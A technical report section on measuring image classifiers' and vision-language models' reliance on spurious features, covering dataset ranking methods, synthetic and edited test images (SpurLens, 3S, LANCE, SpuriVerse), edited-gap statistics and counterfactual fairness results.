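Some public datasets focus on unusual combinations. Plumb and colleagues used two of them, UnRel and SpatialSense, to check their retrained detector outside COCO. These datasets help only if they include the target, and even then they may lack the combination one needs.

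### Ranking a large collection with SpurLens

A large collection may already contain the rare pictures, unlabelled. SpurLens, a method by Hosseini and colleagues, finds them automatically. GPT-4 first lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target, and further questions remove unsuitable candidates, such as parts of the target. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object named in words, then scores every picture for each remaining candidate.

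For each candidate, the researchers take the K pictures with the highest scores and the K with the lowest, where K is 50 or 100. They ask the tested model three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is in each picture. If all the pictures contain the target, they call the difference in "yes" answers between the two groups the perception accuracy (PA) gap, which corresponds to the recall gap. If none do, they call it the hallucination rate (HR) gap, which corresponds to the hallucination gap. They report the candidate with the largest gap.

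The table shows their averages over COCO objects. The "random" column gives the recall gap that the same kind of selection produces when the rankings are meaningless.

| Model | Recall gap | Random | False alarms with the feature | False alarms without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 points | 10.6 points | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
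| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.5 | not reported | 6.8% | 0.3% |

For example, LLaVA often reported birds in pictures that contained a bird feeder but no bird. Warning a model about the strongest spurious feature helped little. On HardImageNet, a set of photographs chosen for their strong spurious features, a warning reduced Llama's recall gap only from 10.4 to 9.6 points. The four open models have 7 to 11 billion parameters, so these results do not cover the largest current systems.

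The random column shows how much picking the largest gap matters. The researchers ranked the pictures at random 16 times, kept the largest gap, and averaged the result over 16 repetitions. For Qwen2-VL, this gave 8.7 points, which is close to what sampling theory predicts. With 100 pictures on each side and an accuracy near 88%, one gap has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the largest of 16 such gaps is about 8 points on average. The measured gap of 15.2 points is clearly larger than chance would produce, but it overstates the typical effect of the selected features. On HardImageNet, the model's gap was 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 from random rankings, so it may be mostly noise.

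One could avoid this bias by choosing the feature on half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half. The selection also differs from model to model, and the researchers caution against using the results to compare models directly.

Pictures near the top or bottom of the ranking are easier to classify correctly as having the feature or not. Human annotators agreed with the detector on about 93% of the COCO pictures they checked and 89% of those from ImageNet, another large photograph collection. But the top pictures may show the feature unusually clearly, which would make the gap larger than for ordinary pictures. Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps shrank as K increased and levelled off at about 60.

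A large K also requires enough pictures without the feature. SpurLens can save the work of labelling a rare group, but it can't add pictures to it. COCO has only 34 pictures of rackets without people, so even with a perfect ranking, the bottom 100 would include 66 pictures with people. At the group accuracies that Plumb and colleagues measured, the recall gap would then appear to be about 15 points instead of 45.

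### Sampling small groups from a generative model

Another approach is to generate more test examples. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes 3S Testing, which trains a generative model on the real test set, uses it to generate many new examples from the small group, and measures the classifier's accuracy on those. A variant called 3S+ pools the synthetic and real examples.

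The generator provides more information about a small group without new data by applying patterns from the whole test set to that group. If income depends on education in much the same way in every demographic group, for example, the large groups provide information about the small ones. This assumes that the groups are alike in this way. Where a small group is different, the synthetic examples can hide the difference.

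The experiments used tables of medical, financial and census data, not images. For reference, the researchers set aside a much larger real dataset and compared each estimate with the accuracy measured on it. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the ordinary test set. But the comparison included only groups with at least 100 real examples, where the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points. Sampling error alone can't explain an average error of 20 points, so the comparison probably also reflects something else.

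The results for single groups are easier to interpret. The next table shows the average error for a small neural network on five racial groups in census data. In this version, the generator learned from the classifier's larger training set.

| Group's share of the data | Real examples | Synthetic examples | Pooled (3S+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.0 points | 6.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 9% | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
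| 3% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Synthetic examples gave better estimates for the three smallest groups and worse ones for the two largest. A sensible rule would be to keep the estimate from natural images wherever its interval is narrow enough.

The choice of generator can matter more than the shortage of data. In another test on the same racial groups, the errors ranged from 0.3 to 17.6 points with CTGAN, the researchers' preferred generator, and from 16 to 38 points with two alternatives. Van Breugel and colleagues express this uncertainty as an interval, based on how much the estimates vary across several generators trained from different random starts. When a group had fewer than 10 real examples, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers recommend collecting more data in such cases. Because the generators are trained on the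 same few examples, they can also make the same mistake, which the intervals would not reflect.

Realistic synthetic data is harder to generate for pictures, because the generator would have to produce rackets without people after training on very few examples. Flaws in the synthetic pictures that have nothing to do with people might also affect a classifier's predictions.

### Combining real and synthetic estimates

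Pooling weights the synthetic examples by how many there are, not by how accurate they are. In the running example, adding 450 synthetic pictures to the 50 real ones in Just Main would give the synthetic estimate a weight of 90%. If that estimate were 15 points too high, the pooled accuracy would be 13.5 points too high on average, about twice the standard error of the real estimate. Generating more synthetic pictures would increase this error while narrowing the calculated interval.

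A better weight depends on the errors of both estimates. If the real estimate has standard error s, and the synthetic estimate has a bias b but negligible random error, the average squared error is lowest when the synthetic estimate has this weight:

s² / (s² + b²)

With s at 6.9 points, a bias of 5 points would justify a weight of about 66%, which would reduce the typical error from 6.9 to about 4 points. A bias of 15 points would justify a weight of only about 18%, which would reduce the error to 6.3 points.

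The bias b is hard to estimate. Comparing real and synthetic pictures within Just Main gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 14 points, because there are only 50 real pictures. Both has 450 real pictures and gives a much more precise estimate, but using that estimate for Just Main assumes that the generator makes the same errors with and without people.

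## Making edited test images for the missing groups

Edits can fill a missing group by adding or removing either the target or the spurious feature, for example by removing the player from a tennis photograph. Several techniques can make these edits.

### Moves between the groups

When the target and the spurious feature usually appear together, Just Main and Just Spurious are the small groups. Four edits can fill them.

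| Edit | From | To | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the spurious feature | Both | Just Main | stays "yes" |
| Add the target | Neither | Just Main | changes to "yes" |
| Add the spurious feature | Neither | Just Spurious | stays "no" |
| Remove the target | Both | Just Spurious | changes to "no" |

Editing the spurious feature is usually safer than editing the target, because the correct label stays the same. An edit to the target can leave the image with a wrong label. For example, if part of the racket's frame is still visible after the racket is removed, the test will count a correct detection as a false alarm.

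The source group also determines what the edited pictures look like. Removing people from Both leaves rackets on tennis courts, sometimes hanging in the air where a player held them, while natural pictures in Just Main may show rackets lying on a bench. Removing rackets from Both leaves people on tennis courts, while natural Just Spurious pictures show people in many places, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms on the edited pictures. Adding people to pictures from Neither avoids this problem and offers plenty of scenes, since that group holds 46% of COCO.

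If the target and the feature rarely appear together, Both is the small group. For example, only about 0.03% of COCO pictures contain both a tie and a cat. Plumb and colleagues note that their search for spurious patterns may miss negative patterns because it removes objects from pictures in Both, and there are few such pictures when the pattern is negative. One could instead add cats to pictures of ties, which make up nearly 3% of COCO.

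Editing an image can't always change its label. Adding or removing a few objects can't turn a runway into a street, so in that experiment the researchers could edit only the planes.

Plumb and colleagues also tried to keep the marks of editing from predicting the label when they edited training pictures. Suppose a training set has 90 pictures each in Both and Neither and 10 each in Just Main and Just Spurious. Their method makes 40 edited copies with each of the four edits in the table, which brings every group to 90. Half of the pictures with a removed object then contain the target, and so do half of the pictures with an added one. This would not be enough in a test set because the marks would still appear only in Just Main and Just Spurious, so their effect on the classifier needs to be measured separately.

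### Covering, filling in and pasting

The simplest way to remove an object is to cover it with a grey box, which requires only the coordinates of a rectangle around the object. Plumb and colleagues add the rule that the box must not cover the target. A rectangle around a player often includes the racket, so following the rule also requires the racket's outline. The box hides the person completely, but it also hides any part of the net or court inside the rectangle, and a tall, narrow box may itself suggest a person.

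Inpainting fills the region with invented background. It usually starts from the object's exact outline, so it preserves more of the surroundings. However, the outline leaves out the object's shadow and reflection, and a classifier that relies on people could still detect a player from the shadow on the court. Where the player's fingers covered the racket handle, the program must also generate the hidden part.

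Removal tools differ in how they treat shadows. LaMa, an inpainting network from 2022, is fast and handles large regions well, but does not explicitly model shadows or reflections. Of the tools compared in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026), ObjectClear has the strongest reported results for removing these effects and preserving the background. *GeoRemover* (2025) describes a method that removes the object from the scene's geometry and then renders the picture again. The tool in *OSOR* (2026) also removes shadows, runs 10.6 times faster than ObjectClear, and corrects for imperfect outlines by predicting which region to remove. For a test set of a few hundred pictures, complete removal matters more than speed.

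Pasting adds an object from another photograph. Plumb and colleagues cut the object out along its outline and place it at the same position in the new picture, as long as it does not cover the target. This requires knowing the object's outline and the location of any target in the new picture. Because the object keeps its original position, a pasted person may stand on a table or float in the sky. The lighting and size can also be wrong.

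The same researchers also tried a method that needs no outlines, only labels for whether a person is present. They trained a simple classifier to recognise people from the network's internal representation of a picture, then shifted the representation across that classifier's boundary. The picture itself doesn't change, so no one can check by eye that the racket is still there after the edit.

### Text-guided editing

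Cutting and filling work for features with an outline. A text-guided editor can also change the weather, a dog's breed or the whole background, given only an instruction or a new caption. Many of these editors use a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture from random noise by removing the noise in steps, guided by text.

Such an editor often redraws the whole picture, so it can alter parts that should stay the same. Some of these side effects come from correlations in the editor's own training data. For example, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE, an earlier method for altering pictures, put dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces look older, because age and beards are correlated in pictures of men.

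A similar error could invalidate a test for spurious features. An editing model trained on images where rackets and players nearly always appear together might remove the racket along with the player. The detector would then correctly report no racket, but the test would wrongly count this as reliance on people.

### LANCE, an automatic pipeline

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole process, from an unedited test picture to a measured drop in accuracy. Their pipeline needs labelled pictures but no outlines:

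1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the picture.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background, an object or an adjective. The researchers trained it on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5.
3. A filter discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the picture's label or to the words they replace.
4. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, redraws the picture to match the new caption.
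5. A second filter checks that the change in the picture corresponds to the change in the caption.
6. The tested classifier labels the original and edited pictures, and the program compares its accuracy on the two sets.

The fourth step is the hardest, because changing one word in a caption can make a diffusion model produce an entirely different picture. To avoid this, the program works backwards from the photograph to the noise the model would have generated it from, then runs the model forwards from that noise with the new caption. During part of this process, it reuses the original picture's attention maps, which record how regions relate to each other, to preserve the layout. Replacing a background requires larger changes to the picture than replacing a colour, so the program tries several settings for each picture.

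The second filter and the choice of setting both use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as points in the same space. The direction from the old picture to the new one should roughly match the direction from the old caption to the new one. The new picture must also be closer to the new caption than to the old caption.

Prabhu and colleagues tested classifiers on the 15 classes of HardImageNet, the collection with strong spurious features. As a control, they ran the photographs through the diffusion model without changing their captions. They also made a comparison set by replacing one random word in each caption.

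| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed, caption unchanged | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Each classifier's accuracy on the reconstructed pictures is within half a point of its accuracy on the originals, so passing a photograph through the diffusion model has little effect by itself. On the edited pictures, accuracy falls by 4 to 8 points.

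The reconstructed pictures in the control contain no edits, so the control does not show that the edits themselves are harmless. The researchers had 15 people rate 50 of the edited pictures, and the raters judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% no longer showed the labelled object and ResNet-50 got all of them wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be 77.9%, and the drop would be 2 points instead of 5.8. For CLIP, random replacements account for 6.1 points of the 8.0-point drop.

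The raters scored the pictures 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for containing only relevant changes, and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. Background changes had the lowest score for carrying out the edit, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. They also had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence, so some of that effect may come from failed edits.

Other edits made the label wrong. For example, replacing the typewriter with a stapler in an image labeled "space bar" also removes the space bar. Stereotypes in the diffusion model also caused unwanted changes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the model altered the person's apparent gender and made the body muscular.

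LANCE's overall accuracy drop combines the effects of many different changes, so it is not a recall gap. To find individual weaknesses, Prabhu and colleagues group similar edits and look for groups with large effects. For example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed to recognise it after the editor had turned the huskies into schnauzers. To measure reliance on a feature chosen in advance, one would write caption changes for that feature only.

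### SpuriVerse, paired groups made from scratch

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated complete pictures with and without a spurious feature. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures.

GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions from four existing collections incorrectly. It then searched these errors for ones that a spurious feature could explain, which left 1,717. Human annotators accepted 194 of these and, where necessary, corrected the features GPT-4o had suggested. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

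For each question, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without it. Stable Diffusion produced ten pictures from each description. People checked that the pictures matched their descriptions and rewrote the descriptions that had not worked. The 3,880 pictures cost about $310.

If "rain" is the target in the umbrella example, the pictures with an umbrella belong to Just Spurious and those without one belong to Neither. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is therefore a hallucination gap. The design can't measure a recall gap because it includes no rainy scenes.

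The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it. This left 124 of 194 questions. Some probably passed by chance, because each group had only ten pictures. A model whose true accuracy was 70% in both groups would show such a drop in about 11% of cases, and a question needed only one of the three models to show it. But 124 questions would be unlikely to pass by chance alone.

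They then tested 15 models. On the original photographs behind the 124 questions, the best score was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 23.4% to 51.5% on the generated pictures with the spurious feature, and from 64.0% to 85.5% on questions drawn at random from the same four collections. The matched pictures without the feature are a better comparison than the random questions. The gap between the generated and random scores is not an estimate of the feature's effect, because the random questions also differ in other ways and GPT-4o's mistakes determined which questions entered the benchmark.

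Telling the models to look out for spurious features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Training on the generated pictures had a larger effect. It raised Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy from 41.6% to 80.0% on photographs with spurious features that the model had not seen in training, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%.

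Generating both groups avoids one weakness of editing, because both contain the same amount of synthetic material. But the pictures with and without an umbrella show different people and streets, so chance differences between scenes add to the error. The generated scenes may also be too simple. Yang, Lee and colleagues attribute the higher scores on generated pictures partly to the pictures' lower complexity.

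### What makes an edit good

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compare methods for altering images and set out the criteria for judging them.

| Criterion | Question | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Did the intended change happen? | A separate classifier looks for the new attribute |
| Minimal change | Did everything else stay the same? | Distance between the original and the edited picture |
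| Realism | Does the result look like a real picture? | Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures |
| Composition | Does an edit that changes nothing return the original? | Distance after one or ten such edits |
| Reversibility | Does the opposite edit restore the original? | Distance after editing and reversing |

LANCE's reconstructed pictures test composition. Melistas and colleagues leave reversibility out of their comparison because some changes can't be undone. After a program removes a tennis player, for example, the picture no longer contains the information needed to restore the same person, so poor reversibility is no reason to reject a removal.

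The usual measures of whether an edit worked can mislead. A classifier used to confirm that a person has been removed may treat a racket as a sign of a person, and so still detect one after a successful edit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) rejects distance scores because an edit that spreads many small changes over the whole image can score well. It also notes that measures such as FID score a whole set of images, so they can't identify individual bad edits.

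### What current editors achieve

Recent image-editing models still trade off making the requested change against preserving the rest of the image. *SpotEdit* (Ghazanfari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on changing an object in a video frame to match a reference picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, BAGEL scored about 0.8 for preserving the background but at most 0.46 for the object. OmniGen2 scored up to 0.72 for the object and at most 0.50 for the background. GPT-4o produced the reference edits, so the scores partly measure similarity to its output.

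Ghazanfari and colleagues also gave image editors instructions about objects that were not in the picture. An editor should then return the picture unchanged, but GPT-4o failed to do so in 92% of such cases with real video frames, and even BAGEL failed in 56%. Someone who wants to edit people out of a large collection of pictures should therefore first select the ones that contain people.

*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 newer editors on 1,200 editing requests. It concludes that they follow complicated instructions with impressive realism, but that current models still have trouble recognising which parts of a picture an instruction doesn't ask them to change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) reports that restricting two recent editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, to an automatically located region reduces unintended changes.

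All of these tools will produce some failed edits, so a validator, either a person or a model, has to accept or reject each picture. Automatic validators make many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to choose which of two edits better preserved the rest of the picture, and it agreed with experts 82% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.1. Another automatic judge matches human judgments only about 70% of the time, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). That survey also describes how good an edit looks as largely independent of whether it follows the instruction, so a realistic picture may not contain the requested change.

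In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) used a more mechanical check on edits by FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object, and the program accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and less than 30% of those outside it changed. About a fifth of the rejected edits passed on a second attempt, and the researchers excluded the rest.

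These limits are loose. An edit could alter a quarter of the background and still pass, and a change to 10% of a person's pixels might only recolour a shirt. Even so, the choice between the two editors hardly affected the results. Ding and colleagues measured how often a model's answers and explanations fitted the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 with one editor and 0.61 with the other, but only 0.54 and 0.53 when GPT-5.2 replaced the original scoring model. The racket test doesn't need a language model to score the answers, because the correct label is known, but its validator must confirm that the person is completely gone and the racket is intact.

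## Turning predictions on edited images into metric estimates

After a validator accepts a set of edited images, the classifier labels each original and its edited version. These pairs of predictions give the accuracy of a group filled with edited images, the edited gap and the prediction-change rate.

Suppose someone removes the spurious feature from 200 of the Both pictures in the running example. The target is still there, so "yes" remains the correct answer.

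| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 138 | 58 | 196 |
| Wrong before the edit | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The edited images now belong to Just Main, and the classifier gets 140 of them right, so its accuracy on the filled group is 70%. If this replaces the accuracy on natural Just Main images, balanced accuracy is (98 + 70 + 70 + 98) / 4 = 84% instead of 81.5%.

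The edited gap is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on their edited versions, here 98 − 70 = 28 points. The prediction-change rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Write b for the number of pictures that go from right to wrong, c for the number that go from wrong to right, and n for the total. Then:

edited gap = (b − c) / n

prediction-change rate = (b + c) / n

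The change rate is therefore never smaller than the edited gap. The two are close in this example because almost all the changes go in one direction. With 30 changes in each direction, the change rate would still be 30%, but the edited gap would be zero. This could happen if many pictures were near the decision threshold and any small disturbance could change their predicted class in either direction.

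The change rate can also be calculated on unlabelled images. *The Matrix Reloaded* calls it the "switch rate" and includes it among several metrics for comparing a model's predictions before and after a change to its input.

An edited gap is meaningful only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Removing the target from a Both picture changes the correct answer to "no". Accuracy on such pictures can be used to estimate accuracy on Just Spurious, but subtracting it from accuracy on Both would compare missed targets with false alarms. For an edited hallucination gap, one should add the spurious feature to pictures from Neither, where the correct answer is "no" before and after the edit. The change rate should also be interpreted differently when an edit adds or removes the target, because the classifier should then change its answer.

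The edited gap should include only originals whose edits passed validation. If the editor fails mostly on crowded pictures, and the classifier is also less accurate on these, its accuracy will be higher on the accepted originals than on Both as a whole.

### The racket detector's 63% and 45.4 points

When Plumb and colleagues used grey boxes to cover the people in photographs, the racket detector's answer changed for 63% of the photographs. Its recall gap, the difference in recall between photographs taken with people and different photographs taken without them, was 45.4 points.

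The 63% counts changes in both directions, so it is not an edited gap either, but it limits what the edited gap could be. The 63% comes from training pictures. If the detector found the racket in 86.6% of these, as it did in the test pictures, it missed 13.4%. Accuracy fell most if every change was from right to wrong, in which case it dropped by 63 points, to 23.6%. It fell least if covering the people made the detector find every racket it had missed before. In that case, 49.6% of the pictures changed from right to wrong, and accuracy dropped by 36.2 points, to 50.4%.

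The edited gap was therefore between about 36 and 63 points, so it could have been smaller or larger than the recall gap. It was probably near the upper end, because a detector that relies on people would seldom miss a racket in the original image and then find it after a box covered the player.

### Splitting the natural gap in two

Adding and subtracting the accuracy on the edited pictures splits the natural recall gap into two parts:

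natural recall gap = (accuracy on Both − accuracy on Both after removal) + (accuracy on Both after removal − accuracy on natural Just Main)

The first bracket is the edited gap, and we call the second the remainder. In the running example, 38 = 28 + 10. The same split works for the hallucination gap, using pictures from Neither before and after adding the feature.

The remainder mixes the marks of editing with differences between the natural groups that have nothing to do with the feature, such as the size of the rackets. To see how these combine, imagine a perfect edit that removes the feature and disturbs nothing else. Call the resulting fall in accuracy the feature's effect. Then:

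edited gap = feature's effect + loss from editing

natural recall gap = feature's effect + loss from other differences between the groups

remainder = loss from other differences − loss from editing

The gaps in the running example could arise from a feature effect of 28 points, no loss from editing, and a 10-point loss from other differences. They could also arise from a feature effect of 20 points, an 8-point loss from editing, and an 18-point loss from other differences. Even a remainder of zero would not prove that the edits were harmless, because the losses from editing and from other differences could cancel. Separating the two losses requires measuring the effect of editing itself.

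The remainder is also hard to estimate precisely. With 200 edited pictures and 50 natural ones, the estimate is 10 ± 15 points, so the data are compatible with no difference between the edited and natural Just Main pictures. If the natural group is empty, one can't calculate the remainder.

### Causal effect or accuracy on real pictures

The edited gap is closer to the feature's effect when editing lowers accuracy less than the other differences between the groups do. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) use the same reasoning in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They argue that natural test sets support only correlational conclusions, such as that an algorithm's accuracy differs between female and male faces in a particular dataset. To reach causal conclusions, they generated synthetic faces and changed one attribute at a time.

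The choice of method can change the result, because a difference between groups of natural photographs can come from an attribute other than the one that defines the groups. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) compared its own experiment with an earlier study of gender classifiers, which used natural photographs and reported biases by gender and skin colour. In the experiment, which varied the attributes directly, the biases were due to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

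However, the perfect edit is an idealisation. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that images and their labels do not determine what a picture would have looked like if one feature had been different, even if we know which features cause which others. Their example is making a face look older in a dataset where most of the older people are men. The edit should not change the person's gender, which is only correlated with age in the data. Ageing does cause grey hair, but the data don't determine how grey this person's hair should become.

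Removing the player in the racket example involves similar choices, because without the player there would be no shadow and the racket would probably not be hanging in the air. Someone who reports an edited gap should therefore state what the edit removes and what it leaves.

The natural gap usually predicts accuracy on real pictures better than the edited gap, because it includes everything else that tends to differ when the feature is absent. If the feature's frequency in pictures with the target fell from 90% to 50%, the natural gap would predict the 15.2-point fall calculated earlier, and the edited gap would predict a fall of 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 points. The 15.2-point prediction is right if the new pictures without the feature resemble the natural Just Main pictures. The edited gap may predict better if the scenes stay the same and only the feature disappears, as when a fixed camera photographs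 a tennis court during and after a match.

### Standard errors for pairs

The original and the edited version of a picture share most of their content, so the two predictions aren't independent. The correct standard error uses the difference within each pair. A picture that goes from right to wrong counts as +1, one that goes from wrong to right as −1, and all others as 0. The mean of these values is the edited gap. With the gap and the change rate written as proportions:

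standard error of the edited gap = √((change rate − edited gap²) / n)

In the example, this is √((0.30 − 0.28²) / 200), or 3.3 points, for a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

Pairing helps because it cancels differences in difficulty between images. If a racket is so blurred that the classifier misses it in both versions of the image, the pair contributes zero to the gap. With two separate samples, one might contain more blurred rackets by chance, and the resulting difference in accuracy would look like an effect of the feature.

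Pairing hardly changes the margin in this example because the classifier got nearly all the originals right, which left little variation in difficulty between pictures for pairing to cancel. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of 6.6 points. The edited gap's margin is smaller than the natural recall gap's 14-point margin mainly because there are 200 edited pictures and only 50 natural ones.

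Pairing helps more when the classifier is less accurate. Suppose another classifier got 118 of 200 pictures right both times and 58 wrong both times, with 22 going from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Its accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. The paired margin for this 10-point gap is 4.6 points, compared with 9.3 for independent samples. Without pairing, the same precision would take about four times as many pictures.

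McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pictures whose result changed. If removing the feature were as likely to help as to harm, the 60 changes in the running example should split roughly evenly. The chance of a split as uneven as 58 to 2 would be less than one in a trillion.

If no prediction changes, the formula gives a margin of zero, so the Wilson interval for the change rate is more informative. With no changes in 200 pictures, that interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. The edited gap can't be larger than the change rate in either direction.

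A bootstrap should resample each original image together with all its edited versions, because these images aren't independent.

Plumb and colleagues apply the same logic to repeated training runs. Their retrained models start from the normally trained ones, so their scores are related. They therefore report the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores rather than of each score.

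None of these margins include the loss from editing. Using more edited images makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the feature's effect if every edit leaves the same kind of smudge.

### Why SPIRE's main metrics use only natural images

Plumb and colleagues calculate group accuracies, both gaps, and performance on the balanced distribution from natural images alone, so that a model can't improve its scores by using editing artifacts.

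Suppose someone retrains the classifier in the running example on pictures with grey boxes, and it learns to answer "yes" whenever it sees a box. If the test covers the spurious feature in Both pictures with the same kind of box, the classifier will get all the edited pictures right. The edited gap will be 98 − 100 = −2 points, as if the reliance had disappeared. On natural Just Main pictures, accuracy could still be 60%, which is a recall gap of 38 points.

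SPIRE's retraining could encourage a milder version of this. For rare targets such as rackets, it adds equal numbers of edited pictures with and without the target. About half of the training pictures with editing marks then contain a racket, compared with 3% of all pictures, so the marks become evidence for rackets. The researchers considered adding edited pictures with the target at its ordinary frequency instead, which would make the marks uninformative. They chose one half because it maximises the penalty for relying on the marks and they did not intend to measure accuracy on edited pictures.

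They also ran an evaluation on edited pictures, but treat it as an additional sanity check. It measures the change rate for every move between groups that differ by one object. The results depend on the kind of edit, and a model can easily do well on a kind it was trained on, so they left out results for edits that a model had seen in training. SPIRE's models were trained with grey boxes, so they tested them on inpainted pictures. SPIRE improved the results of every inpainting test except the one that removed the spurious object from Just Spurious pictures, where results got worse for some strengths of correlation.

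For the normally trained models, evaluations on natural and edited images generally agreed. In the experiment with 13 pairs of COCO objects, the pairs whose balanced accuracy fell as the correlation grew stronger also tended to show larger increases in the change rate.

The argument that a model can cheat by using the marks left by editing is strongest for models trained on edited images. A classifier that has never seen such images can't have learned to use those marks, although they may still affect its accuracy. It is therefore easier to justify filling a group with edited images for an ordinary classifier than for one retrained with the same editing tool. Plumb and colleagues themselves made an exception for skin lesions, where one group had too few natural images.

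*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, screens each candidate feature on real training texts before generating edited ones. The test uses texts that contain the feature but don't have the label associated with it. The feature passes if the classifier predicts that label significantly more often on these texts than on texts without the feature. This comparison resembles a hallucination gap.

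Screening features for a significant effect first avoids editing images for features that seem to have no influence. However, a rare combination of class and feature may provide too few examples for a significant result, so the screening could reject features for which edited images would be most useful.

### Edited faces and natural group gaps

A classifier can give consistent answers on edited pairs and still have a large gap between natural groups. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two sets of edited faces, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, made from the test pictures of CelebA and of LFW, a collection of news photographs. In this report's terms, the spurious feature is apparent sex, and the target is blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

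The researchers edited the pictures with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". Five people then judged each pair of original and edited pictures, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three of them judged correct. Only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs remained. Five other people checked these and found that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 97% of the CelebA pictures and 99% of the LFW ones. Hair colour and smiling stayed the same in about 96% and 94%.

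The filtering also changed the mix of pictures. In CelebA, the validators rejected 57% of the edits to pictures of women and 80% of the edits to pictures of men, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs began as pictures of women.

The researchers measured the change rate on these pairs and the group gap on the full natural test sets. Their group gap is the larger of the absolute recall gap and the absolute hallucination gap. The table shows averages over four training runs.

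| Classifier | CelebA change rate | CelebA group gap | LFW change rate | LFW group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Edited pictures added to training | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Counterfactual pairing (CP) | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CKD) | 4.4% | 13.2 | 7.9% | 1.9 |

CP trains a classifier to produce similar outputs for a picture and its edited version. On CelebA, it cut the change rate by three quarters but did not reduce the group gap. The gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points, but this increase is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the normally trained classifier (5.6 points), so it may be due to chance.

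Jung and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to attributes that are correlated with sex but unchanged by the edit, such as hair length. They prove that if a classifier's predictions never change when the edit changes a person's apparent sex, its group gap is at most the greatest change in predictions that a different hair length could cause, averaged over the ways the target can appear. This limit is zero if the classifier also ignores hair length. If the classifier is sensitive to hair length, the gap may be large but does not have to be. In the decomposition above, a classifier unaffected by the edit has an edited gap of zero, so the remainder equals the whole natural gap.

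To test the explanation, the researchers lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA pictures. This changed 15.3% of the normally trained classifier's predictions, 20.4% of the CP classifier's and 10.9% of the CKD classifier's. CP had made the classifier less sensitive to the edited facial features, but apparently more sensitive to hair length.

CKD trains a classifier to match the average of the internal representations that a normally trained "teacher" network produces for each picture and its edited version. This transfers the teacher's weaker reliance on hair length. CKD reduced both the change rate and the group gap, so the two can improve together.

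The group gap can also fall much more than the change rate. On LFW, MFD, a method that reduces differences between groups, lowered the group gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points but the change rate only from 18.1% to 16.1%, a drop of about one standard deviation.

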